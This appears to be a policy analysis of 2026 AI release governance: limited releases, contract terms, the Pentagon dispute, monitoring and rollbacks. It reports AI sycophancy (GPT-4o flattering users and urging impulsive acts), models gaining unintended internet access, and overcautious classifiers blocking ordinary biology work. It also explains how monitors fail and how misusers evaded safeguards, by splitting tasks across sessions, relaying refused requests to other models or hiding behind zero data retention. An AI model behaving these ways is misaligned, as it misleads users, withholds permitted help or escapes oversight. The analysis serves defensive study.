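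Anthropic replies that these partners maintain software that nearly everyone uses, so a flaw fixed at Microsoft or in the Linux kernel also protects a small hospital that never gets the model. This is a good reason to start with them. But it applies less to organisations that run unusual or home-made software, which no partner will scan, and it doesn't explain why the list should stay short once the urgent work is done. The October tiers address part of the complaint, but Anthropic still chooses who gets in. For the top tier, it chooses together with the US government, so a foreign power company's access may depend on that government's approval.

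Others doubted Anthropic's motives. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, compares the announcement to OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 in 2019 and says it had "elements of a publicity stunt". Anthropic had the strongest model at the time, so it lost little by holding it back and gained a lot of attention. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because OpenAI was worried about abuse it had not seen, while Anthropic had working exploits. Partners have since confirmed many of the flaws. Mozilla, for example, found and fixed 271 in a single version of Firefox. Anthropic probably welcomed the attention too, but that does not mean the decision was unjustified.

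Adding members also raises the risk of leaks, because each new organisation brings staff whose accounts a thief could use. The programmes therefore ask for security keys and short-lived passwords for software. A stolen account is much less serious than stolen weights because the developer can close it.

Finally, rivals develop similar models. On 2 June Anthropic said it expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards. By autumn the gap had narrowed considerably. On one hacking benchmark, Anthropic lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber at 61% and its own Mythos 5.1 at 61.7%. The scores are only roughly comparable because each company's models faced different tasks. Anthropic's standard model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 67.6% with its safeguards off. By the end of the year, an ability that Anthropic had given to about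 50 organisations in April was fairly ordinary for a frontier model.

Supporters of limited release accept this, but argue that the approach was only meant to give defenders time, and that even a few months matter if defenders use them to fix the most important flaws. Whether that is enough depends on how many flaws they fix.

### What defenders did with the time

Organisations that control their own code did well at finding and fixing flaws. In a 22 May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Cloudflare, which runs much of the internet's infrastructure, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla had made 271 fixes, more than ten times as many as two versions earlier with Opus 4.6. Palo Alto Networks' latest release contained over five times as many patches as usual.

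Open-source projects, which volunteers often maintain, were much slower to fix flaws. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 projects and reported 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they had no time to write the fixes. Even before this, the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* had described maintainers as under more stress than ever, partly because of a flood of AI-written bug reports.

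In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), security expert Bruce Schneier welcomed the discoveries but thought it strange that almost none had led to a patch. He also objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures it would not explain. VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, checked Anthropic's public ledger in June. It found that the list of fixed flaws had not grown since the ledger launched nearly three weeks earlier, and that the one publicly numbered flaw in Anthropic's original announcement was missing.

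Anthropic had partly prepared for this criticism. For each flaw it publishes a hash, a short code computed from the details, and later reveals the details. Anyone can then recompute the code and confirm that Anthropic did not change its account. The match proves that a report existed, but not that the flaw was serious. The missing flaw has since appeared on Anthropic's list.

By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of all severities in open-source software and knew of 97 patches (Openwall, 2026). By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 flaws and knew of 629 patches (Anthropic, 2026).

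| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known patches | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Seven months after the launch of Project Glasswing, maintainers were falling further behind. The share of patched flaws had doubled, but the backlog had tripled. The comparison is rough because the November figures include flaws found by other Claude models. Those figures may also make maintainers look slower than they are, because some of the about 3,200 reports sent without an outside check are probably false alarms, and Anthropic misses some patches that maintainers release quietly.

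Project Glasswing launched only 63 days before the general release of Fable 5, and the 150 organisations that joined on 2 June had at most a week's head start. Fable 5's classifiers presumably extended the head start by keeping most attackers from using the model's hacking skills, but the extension lasts only until someone defeats the classifiers or a rival developer releases a similar model without them.

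Systems can remain at risk after a patch is released, because attackers can study the fix to find the flaw and then target anyone who hasn't installed it. Axios reports that in Anthropic's tests, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a Windows flaw that was already public. Many organisations take weeks to install updates. Three security bodies wrote in a joint report, quoted by CyberScoop, that organisations are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term.

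Limited release therefore helped most where one company could find a flaw, fix it and send the update to its users, as Mozilla can. Elsewhere, there were too few people to check and fix flaws, and better models made the shortage worse by finding more of them. Businesses that used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 on their own code patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, over three times the number of open-source patches Anthropic had counted by November. In August Anthropic set up a $35 million fund for open-source security, but it provides credits for using Claude, and a maintainer still has to read each patch Claude writes and decide whether to accept it.

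## Can contract terms govern a release?

Anthropic did not block requests from Project Glasswing's members, so it relied largely on their promise to do only cybersecurity work. Developers put such promises into four kinds of contract: terms of use for ordinary customers, licences for open-weight models, agreements with chosen partners, and larger deals with investors, cloud hosts and governments. Customers and downloaders accept prewritten terms for a model that is already available. In a negotiated deal, either side can refuse to sign, which may delay the release.

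### From a broken rule to a lawsuit

Terms of use start with a list of prohibited uses. Anthropic's usage policy forbids certain "applications for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Customers must accept the policy before using the model, but this screens out almost nobody, because someone who plans to break a rule loses nothing by agreeing to it.

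A customer who uses a model to write phishing emails can breach the developer's terms only after getting the model. The developer then has to notice the breach, which is difficult. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) points out that a phishing email can look identical to a harmless one. If the developer notices, it can suspend the account, although the customer may open another. A lawsuit comes last and can take years, long after the victims have received the emails.

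Licences for open-weight models follow the same sequence, but the developer can do less at each step. A licence for the image generator Stable Diffusion, for example, forbids using it to "defame, disparage or otherwise harass others". The developer can't see what people make on their own computers, and it has no accounts to suspend. It can revoke the licence, but people can still run the copies they have downloaded.

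California's AI Transparency Act requires a company that licenses a generative AI system to make licensees preserve the system's ability to label its output as AI-made. If the company learns that a licensee has removed that ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must stop using the system. Revocation could work well against a business with an address and a reputation, but it is much less useful against an anonymous downloader. It also depends on the company finding out about the removal.

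Developers have nevertheless presented such terms to governments as safeguards. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration asked for comments on open-weight models, and Meta replied that its policy for Llama 2 "prohibits specific high risk use cases". In its recommendations, the agency raised the possibility that a government body could review and approve licences before developers publish weights. A licence could then delay a release, but only because an official could withhold approval.

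### Would a court enforce the terms?

When Henderson and Lemley wrote in 2024, no model developer had sued for money or an injunction over a breach of its terms. Developers had only suspended some accounts. Henderson and Lemley think the companies' legal case is weak. The cost of suing seems an unlikely explanation, since some of these companies are among the largest in the world.

A licence gives permission to do something that the law would otherwise forbid, and for software that law is usually copyright. But copyright may not protect model weights, because they are numbers used to carry out a procedure. Developers probably don't own what their models write either, and several disclaim ownership or assign it to the user. If nobody owns the weights or the output, a user may not need a licence to use them.

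A developer could argue instead that the user broke a contract, regardless of who owns the model. But under a doctrine called preemption, federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that would in effect recreate copyright. Courts in some parts of the United States won't enforce a promise not to copy something that copyright doesn't protect. Federal laws against hacking and breaking copy protection offer only limited help.

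Even a valid contract binds only the people who agreed to it. If a customer posts a model's answers online, a competitor that never accepted the terms can use those answers to train a rival model. Terms that forbid competition are especially weak because they may also conflict with antitrust law, while terms that forbid harmful uses are more likely to be enforceable.

Almost all licences for open image generators prohibit sexual images of people who have not consented. Many users made such images anyway, and Henderson and Lemley found no case of a model developer suing them. The San Francisco City Attorney did sue website operators who had misused open models, but under California's business law rather than the licences, so the city didn't need to show that the operators had agreed to any terms.

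Henderson and Lemley see advantages in weak terms, because strong ones could discourage honest research and protect incumbents from competition. They would prefer legislators rather than companies to decide which uses of AI to restrict, although they accept that this would leave developers with even fewer tools against misuse. Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, propose voiding problematic terms and penalising companies that accumulate unenforceable ones. These are arguments about how courts and legislators should treat the terms, and a judge could still side with a developer, but the ruling would only punish a breach after the release.

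### Partners, investors and hosts

Chosen partners must sign an agreement before they get access, and the developer can withhold the model from anyone who refuses. This applied to Project Glasswing and to the four institutions that studied GPT-2 for OpenAI in 2019, and it applies to testers who must accept confidentiality terms. The signing requirement limits who receives the model. Once a partner has access, a clause about permitted uses works much like any customer's terms, except that the developer knows who made the promise and the partner has more to lose by breaking it.

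The known terms of Anthropic's deals with investors and suppliers mostly concern money and ownership, though these companies might have enough leverage to demand a say over releases. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets and that Amazon's stake is capped at 12%. Neither term makes a release depend on the investor's consent. The revenue targets may encourage earlier releases, because Anthropic earns nothing from the public on a model it holds back.

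Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review releases, according to Microsoft's (2023) statement for the UK's AI safety summit. The board's processes dated from 2021. The two companies agreed on capability thresholds that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in another product. Microsoft wrote that they had applied the process to several frontier models, including GPT-4. The board could have governed releases if both companies had to satisfy it and neither went ahead without it.

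Microsoft reportedly tested GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the board's clearance. The claim comes from a New Yorker investigation published in April 2026, based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews, which Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. Al-Sibai's *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago* had earlier described signs that the chatbot was having serious problems there months before its launch in the West.

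The test was a release because its users were members of the public, and it took place before OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023. Microsoft's statement that the board reviewed GPT-4 could still be true if the review covered a different launch. The board was weak because Microsoft already had the model, so OpenAI could object but apparently had no practical way to prevent the test. A requirement for joint consent is much stronger if the company that wants to proceed can't get the model until the other one agrees.

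It is unclear whether the board still exists. OpenAI's 2025 framework leaves the decision to its own chief executive and directors, which suggests that any remaining joint review has become less important.

### Anthropic's two limits on military use

The hardest test of use limits in a contract came from the Pentagon, which the US government now calls the Department of War. It had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, through other companies' platforms since March 2025. Claude Gov's usage policy was looser than the public one and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning the use of force by systems that act without human control.

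The California court called the policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts or enforce the policy by technical means, so the Pentagon could have broken it without Anthropic knowing. Claude Gov did include a monitor that gave prompts risk scores, but it couldn't block anything, and Anthropic had no access to the scores. Commercial models do apply technical limits, which users meet immediately. In 2025 ordinary Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners resolved the problem.

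In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon wanted a clause allowing it and its contractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the bans on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. He also argued that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do with data on Americans. This matters because a clause allowing "all lawful uses" protects people only as well as the law does.

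Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, objected to a supplier having any veto over military decisions. On 24 February 2026 he gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The supply-chain risk label is meant to exclude from government systems any supplier that might compromise them. The court later noted that the two threats contradicted each other, because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential to national security.

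Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do business with it. The formal supply chain risk designation followed in early March. It was the first applied to an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

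The Pentagon had a practical reason for concern. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that the questioning raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to that use. Michael also said that Anthropic had offered exceptions to its two limits if officials called for permission in real time. A commander could reasonably dislike making that call in the middle of an operation.

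Thayer (2026) of the America First Policy Institute argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier of essential military AI creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses. This is a good reason to choose another supplier but a weaker reason for the designation, particularly as Michael told Amodei on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed it, that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on contract language.

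### Two courts disagree

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. Their rulings differ partly because the laws define a supply-chain risk differently.

| | District court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| What counts as a risk | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person may manipulate a product to deny its function |
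| Early ruling | Suspended the designation on 26 March | Refused to suspend it on 8 April |
| Main ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September |
| Reason for the government's action | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic had no way to access, change or shut down a deployed model. The government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic had a back door. Its remaining justification was a lack of trust, based largely on Anthropic's statements to the press. Lin ruled that the government had punished the company for protected speech. She also found that Hegseth had misused the procurement law, but said that the Pentagon remained free to choose its suppliers.

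The appeals court in Washington accepted that Anthropic had good intentions but held that the 2018 law does not require bad intent. It considered future versions of Claude as well as the copies already in use, because the Pentagon would eventually need new versions and Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains one. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson read "manipulate" as requiring deception or subversion, which an openly stated restriction does not involve. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the Secretary's demands and being designated a threat.

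Bot Mutiny reports that the appeals court had "no quarrel" with the California ruling on the narrower law. The laws' different definitions explain why one designation could fall while the other stood, but not why the courts disagreed about the government's motive. Lin saw the government retaliating for speech, while the majority in Washington saw a buyer rejecting a supplier that would not accept an essential term.

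On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

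### OpenAI's deal and the power to refuse

Within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own deal to supply AI for classified work. Hegseth had ordered in January that every Pentagon AI contract include "any lawful use" language, so OpenAI's presumably includes it. Anthropic wanted its contract to forbid two uses, while OpenAI seems to rely on a "safety layer" around the model, which the Pentagon reportedly agreed to.

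A technical layer could block a request before the model answers, which Anthropic's contract could not do. But its value depends on what it blocks and who can change it. In an internal memo quoted by the California court, Amodei called OpenAI's layer "safety theater". His company was a rival that had just lost its place, so his criticism is weak evidence of how well the layer works. A layer that allows every lawful use also wouldn't resolve his objection that surveillance law is out of date.

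Before the Pentagon approves a new Claude model for operational use, it and outside cloud providers test the model's security and behaviour. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests. The Pentagon can therefore delay or prevent a model's release to its own users, but not to anyone else. Anthropic's usage policy only restricted what Pentagon users could do with a model they already had.

Anthropic's strongest power over the Pentagon's use of Claude was that it could refuse a new agreement. It would not accept the clause, so the deployment on GenAI.mil did not go ahead on the Pentagon's terms. Refusing was expensive, and it would have been less effective if Hegseth had carried out his threat to compel supply. The Pentagon could also still get a capable model from a competitor.

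A contract governs a release when people can't get the model until both sides have signed, and when at least one side is prepared to refuse. Project Glasswing met these conditions because Anthropic chose its members and kept the model from everyone else. Ordinary terms of use don't meet them, because the developer offers them to everyone and almost everyone accepts. Once people have the model, a contract mainly helps assign blame. It can give the developer grounds to close an account or end a deal, and it may help a court decide who should pay for damage.

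## What can monitoring after release do, and can it be a condition of release?

A developer can act on a broken contract only if it notices the breach. For a served model, it can look for breaches by monitoring, which means checking how customers use the model and following up anything suspicious. Monitoring starts when the first customer gets access, so it cannot delay that access. But a developer can refuse to release a model to the public until its monitoring works well enough.

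### From a flagged message to a ban

Monitoring starts with automated checks, because no company could employ enough people to read every conversation. Anthropic's plan for meeting its ASL-3 standard uses real-time classifiers, which can block an exchange before the user gets a useful answer, and more powerful classifiers that run offline and look for signs of jailbreaks.

To detect images of child sexual abuse, software computes a hash of each uploaded file and compares it with the hashes of known images. Matching is quick and makes few mistakes, but it only finds copies of images already on the list. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2026. Of these, 12,614 came from hash matches and 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for uncatalogued images (Anthropic, 2026).

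Some misuse is visible only across many conversations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group split the work over many sessions so that no single session revealed the group's purpose, and Anthropic's safeguards blocked many requests but not all. In another case, a procurement manager in Moscow asked for supplier lists and draft emails that looked mundane one at a time. To catch users like these, a developer has to review accounts over days or weeks, checking how the sessions fit together, where the logins come from and which accounts share a connection.

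Human investigators can use context that a classifier doesn't have. In May 2026 Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application that proposed altering the chikungunya virus in ways that might make it more dangerous. Investigators looked further because the work was due to take place at a military research institute. They found a platform that disguised where its traffic came from and served dozens of life scientists in regions where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and told other AI companies and government authorities, but the operator was back within days.

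Leads also come from outside the company. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodian network that OpenAI began investigating after a tip from WhatsApp. Users sometimes reveal their own plans, as when an influence operation in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) asked ChatGPT to polish internal work reports that discussed how to stay hidden.

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day, so software must make nearly all of these decisions. Anthropic (2025) reported 690,000 bans for the first half of 2025. More customers, more fake accounts and stricter detection could all have contributed to the rise, but the totals don't show how much each did. Banned users filed 398,000 appeals in the 2026 period and won 42,000, or about 11%. That rate is a poor guide to how many bans were mistakes, because a criminal with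 many accounts may not bother to appeal and an honest customer may give up.

Full investigations are much rarer. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company disrupted just over 40 networks in about 20 months. Because the people behind a banned account can carry on elsewhere, both companies also share what they learn with partners and authorities. This sharing is separate from any incident reporting the law requires.

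### Nine real alarms among 10,000 false ones

A hypothetical example shows why monitoring needs several stages. A developer serves 10 million conversations a day, of which 10 are dangerous. Its classifier catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. That produces about 10,000 false alarms a day, so only about 1 in 1,100 flagged conversations is dangerous.

If an alarm takes 10 minutes to review, one person can get through 48 in an eight-hour day. A team of 50 could review 2,400, about a quarter of the total, and would see about two of the nine real ones. The queue would grow by about 7,600 a day.

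The developer then adds a second stage, a slower, more thorough model that rereads only the flagged conversations. Suppose it clears 99% of the false alarms but also clears one of the nine correctly flagged conversations.

| | Dangerous conversations | Harmless conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Total per day | 10 | 9,999,990 |
| Flagged by the first stage | 9 | About 10,000 |
| Still flagged after the second stage | 8 | About 100 |

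Three people can now review all the alarms in a day, and about 1 in 14 alarms is real. But the system now misses two dangerous conversations a day instead of one.

Real systems use the same design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a month-long trial on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the classifiers judged real requests without changing the answers. A first check that uses little compute sent about 5.5% of the traffic to a second classifier, a specially trained version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. Together they would have refused 0.05% of queries, and they added 3.5% to the compute used. At those rates, out of 10 million queries, the second classifier would check 550,000 and the system would refuse 5,000, some of them presumably correctly. An earlier version, in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), raised the refusal rate by 0.38% on 5,000 sampled conversations.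 The two figures suggest that false alarms became less common, though they aren't directly comparable because one counts queries and the other conversations.

A second stage can also lose more of the real alarms than it does in the example. Anthropic monitors its own staff's use of AI agents in two stages, and Mowshowitz notes that the second cut false alarms about 185-fold but in two cases lost most of the real ones. With the invented numbers above, that would leave about 54 false alarms and perhaps four of the nine real ones. Mowshowitz thinks this is probably tolerable if the losses are random, because enough real alarms remain to reveal a problem. If the losses follow a pattern, a model or a user might learn to act in ways the second stage misses.

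The second stage in this design can only remove alarms. A developer can instead run several classifiers side by side and act if any of them fires, which catches more misuse but also raises more false alarms. Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, shows why extra classifiers may help less than expected. If each classifier $j$ misses a share $\varepsilon_j$ of dangerous conversations independently, except in a share $\gamma$ of cases where one shared weakness may defeat them all, the chance that every classifier misses is at most

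$$\gamma + (1-\gamma)\prod_j \varepsilon_j.$$

Two independent classifiers that each miss 10% of cases would together miss 1%. If they shared a weakness that affected 5% of cases, they could together miss about 6%, and adding a third classifier of the same quality would only reduce that to 5.1%. Classifiers that share training data or an underlying model are likely to share weaknesses, so a developer may gain more by building one of them differently than by adding another of the same kind.

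### How much harm comes before a ban

The harm a user does before being banned is roughly the rate of harm multiplied by the time the developer takes to notice and act. For example, a hypothetical attacker who breaks into two organisations a day will have breached two if the ban takes a day, 14 if it takes a week and 42 if it takes three weeks. A long review queue therefore increases the harm, because reviewers take longer to reach real alarms when they have to work through false ones first.

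Disguising the work also delays detection. If the developer has a 90% chance of catching each of the attacker's conversations, it will usually catch the first. If disguise reduces that chance to 5%, the developer will take 20 conversations on average to catch one, and there is a 36% chance that it misses all of the first 20. These figures assume that each conversation has the same independent chance of being caught.

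The break-ins that Anthropic investigated in 2026 often happened faster than this. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. They also stole victims' keys to Claude, and one of them used such a key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign on stolen keys, mixing the requests with those of the keys' real owners. The time the attackers spent using the keys may differ from the time Anthropic took to notice. But when a break-in takes three hours, even a same-day ban can come too late to protect the first victim.

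Monitoring is more likely to work against slow projects. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about adapting bird flu to mammals, and the research plan was still in its early phases. Anthropic judged that Claude had given limited help, mostly clerical work on data and study design. A developer that finds such a project after two weeks may still have time to intervene.

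### What monitoring misses

Closing an account doesn't take back what the user has already obtained through it. The ShinyHunters affiliates copied more than a terabyte of data from one technology company, including millions of payment card records. The group in Yemen had already built simulation tools that could run offline without Claude, and it had test-fired a rocket, apparently without success.

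Users can also move to a model the developer doesn't run. The chikungunya platform's operator built a system that sent requests to a more permissive competitor when Claude would refuse them, and Claude wrote much of the code because the operator described it as a fix for excessive refusals. A Chinese defence researcher working on air-defence targeting ran a private model alongside Claude. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) found that attackers may use different models at different points in an operation, so each company may see only part of it. If one of those models is open-weight and run on the attacker's own computers, its developer can't see how it is used there.

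Privacy rules limit monitoring even on the developer's own servers. Some customers have zero data retention, meaning the provider doesn't store their conversations. Honest businesses have good reasons to want this, but the chikungunya platform used it to hide what its users were asking, and those users kept reaching Claude that way after the ban. Privacy controls can also slow ordinary repairs. Willison, in *Anthropic*, quotes the company as saying that it struggled to trace some faults in 2025 partly because its engineers had limited access to the conversations where the faults appeared.

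Anthropic now argues that it needs to retain some data and verify users' institutions before it can safely offer advanced biology capabilities. Eslamimehr would keep only minimal records by default, encrypt any raw evidence and delete it on a schedule. An independent person would have to approve any step that affects a user, because a dangerous-looking message doesn't prove that its writer means harm. These rules would protect users better, but waiting for approval could delay a ban, so the developer should probably be able to block individual answers while it waits.

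Classifiers also miss kinds of misuse that nobody trained them to find. Two researchers, one working for a national programme, used Claude to redesign toxins and venoms, and the biology classifier mostly let them continue. It worked as designed, because it was meant to stop novices from making known weapons, and the same research could lead to painkillers. Anthropic added classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development only recently, after its investigators began to find people using Claude for conventional weapons.

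### Rolling back a model

A developer that hosts its own model can restore an earlier version when the fault lies in the model rather than the user. OpenAI did this in April 2025 after an update made GPT-4o sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it had seen signs of a problem in user feedback and internal signals, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. The full rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours.

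One likely cause was a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Its tests before launch had looked good, but none measured sycophancy. It had also given the update to a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway.

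In 2026, Anthropic reversed changes to product settings rather than a whole model. For six weeks, users had complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had got worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the cause was three unrelated changes made in March and April. Each affected different users at different times, so the complaints didn't seem to describe the same problem. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* dates the last fix to 20 April. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* says that in the separate 2025 episode, users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic didn't start investigating until late that month.

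Anthropic made a much larger withdrawal in June 2026, when it halted access to its most advanced models, but it did so after the US government had declared them a security risk (Good Morning America, *Anthropic halts access to powerful AI model*, 2026).

OpenAI concluded from the GPT-4o episode that its tests will never catch everything, and that real use helps reveal subtle problems. This is a serious argument against expecting proof of safety before launch. Developers can't easily reproduce in testing what happens when millions of people ask a model for personal advice, or anticipate every harmless question that will trigger a classifier.

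However, the GPT-4o case supports the argument less well than it first appears to. The small trial also involved real use, and its results were misleading because it measured whether people liked the answers. The expert testers had noticed something before the launch. A dedicated test for sycophancy might have caught the problem, and OpenAI has since added one. OpenAI also promised that concerns about a model's behaviour could block a launch even when the measurements look good, and planned an optional early trial for some updates so that volunteers could give more detailed feedback.

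Learning from use also makes much more sense when the developer can undo the damage. Restoring the old GPT-4o ended the flattery, although it couldn't reverse any decision someone had made on the model's advice. A developer shouldn't wait for a real attack to find out whether its model helps people make biological weapons.

### A tested classifier as a condition of launch

A safety framework can make monitoring a condition of release by requiring a classifier to pass its tests before launch. Anthropic's ASL-3 plan lists classifiers among the measures a model needs to meet that standard. If the classifier fails, a developer that follows its framework will delay the launch or restrict what the public gets.

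Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with deliberately strict classifiers after its tests indicated that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), refining the biology classifier first would have delayed the launch by weeks or months. At launch, the classifier blocked almost all biology questions, including many about lab results or biology homework.

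Over the following weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts and retrained it. In August the company announced an update that cut biology-related diversions by about 85% in its tests. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

Making a classifier more sensitive catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms, so Anthropic had to choose which errors to accept. For the 2025 version, *Constitutional Classifiers* first set limits on false alarms, such as an increase of at most 0.5% on one collection of ordinary conversations, and then looked for the settings that caught the most jailbreaks. With Fable 5, Anthropic gave priority to catching dangerous requests and reduced false alarms later. That order seems right when a miss could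 be catastrophic, but it means the classifier wrongly flags more requests from honest users until it is improved.

Some evidence suggests that strict classifiers change what determined users can get. The bird flu researcher did all the work on Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's less capable models. Anthropic attributes this to the stronger classifiers on its more capable models, which block that kind of research. The researcher still got some help, so older models with weaker protection can undermine a launch condition that applies only to new ones.

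When a classifier is a condition of release, the developer has still only promised to run it. To show that it works, the developer needs evidence that it stops attacks and that it is running everywhere it should. Red-teaming can provide evidence that it stops attacks. The month-long trial on Sonnet 4.5 traffic measured refusals well, but it couldn't measure the share of attacks caught, because nobody knows how many real attacks the traffic contained.

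Anthropic's largest known failure was of the second kind. The gap in its weapons filters for contractors, which The Next Web dates from May 2025 to April 2026, covered roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. Mowshowitz attributes the gap to a label that marked the traffic as internal use. Because the filters did not cover this traffic, even a perfect classifier would have blocked none of it. Mowshowitz worries most that similar gaps exist elsewhere, and suspects that someone who claims to have beaten the classifiers may have found a route without any.

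Records help only if someone checks them. Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during tests, and according to Mowshowitz, the company noticed only when incidents at OpenAI prompted it to review its logs.

Eslamimehr proposes a stricter launch condition. Before a release, the developer would sign a manifest that records the test results, unresolved problems, access limits, monitoring arrangements, rollback plan and an expiry date. The model would not be eligible for release if the tests or protections fell short of the manifest's requirements. Monitors could later restrict the service or restore an approved version. Eslamimehr proves some properties of the design mathematically. The experiment compared how ten existing models answered harmful and harmless requests, so it doesn't show how the manifest would work in a live service.

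A signature can prove who approved a manifest and that nobody has altered it since, but it can't prove that the classifier is running. A developer could check that each day by using every route to the model to send test messages that should trigger the classifier, then restricting any route where one gets through. This would take little effort, and it might have exposed the contractor gap within a day if the list of routes had included the one contractors used.

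## When did the US government hold back or reverse a release in 2026?

A developer normally decides whether its safeguards are good enough for a launch. In June 2026 the US government stepped in twice. On 12 June it issued an order that led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 from everyone, three days after launching them. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to about 20 organisations instead of the public. Both came within a month of an executive order in which the government said it did not intend to license AI models.

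### What Executive Order 14409 says

On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* reports that he had put off an earlier version, saying he did not want to threaten America's lead over China. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) adds that lobbying reportedly cut the government's early access to new models from 90 days to 30.

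Most of the order is about defending government computers and critical infrastructure, but Section 3 deals with new models. It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of a model's hacking abilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. Because the test measures only hacking ability, a model that was excellent at designing toxins but mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

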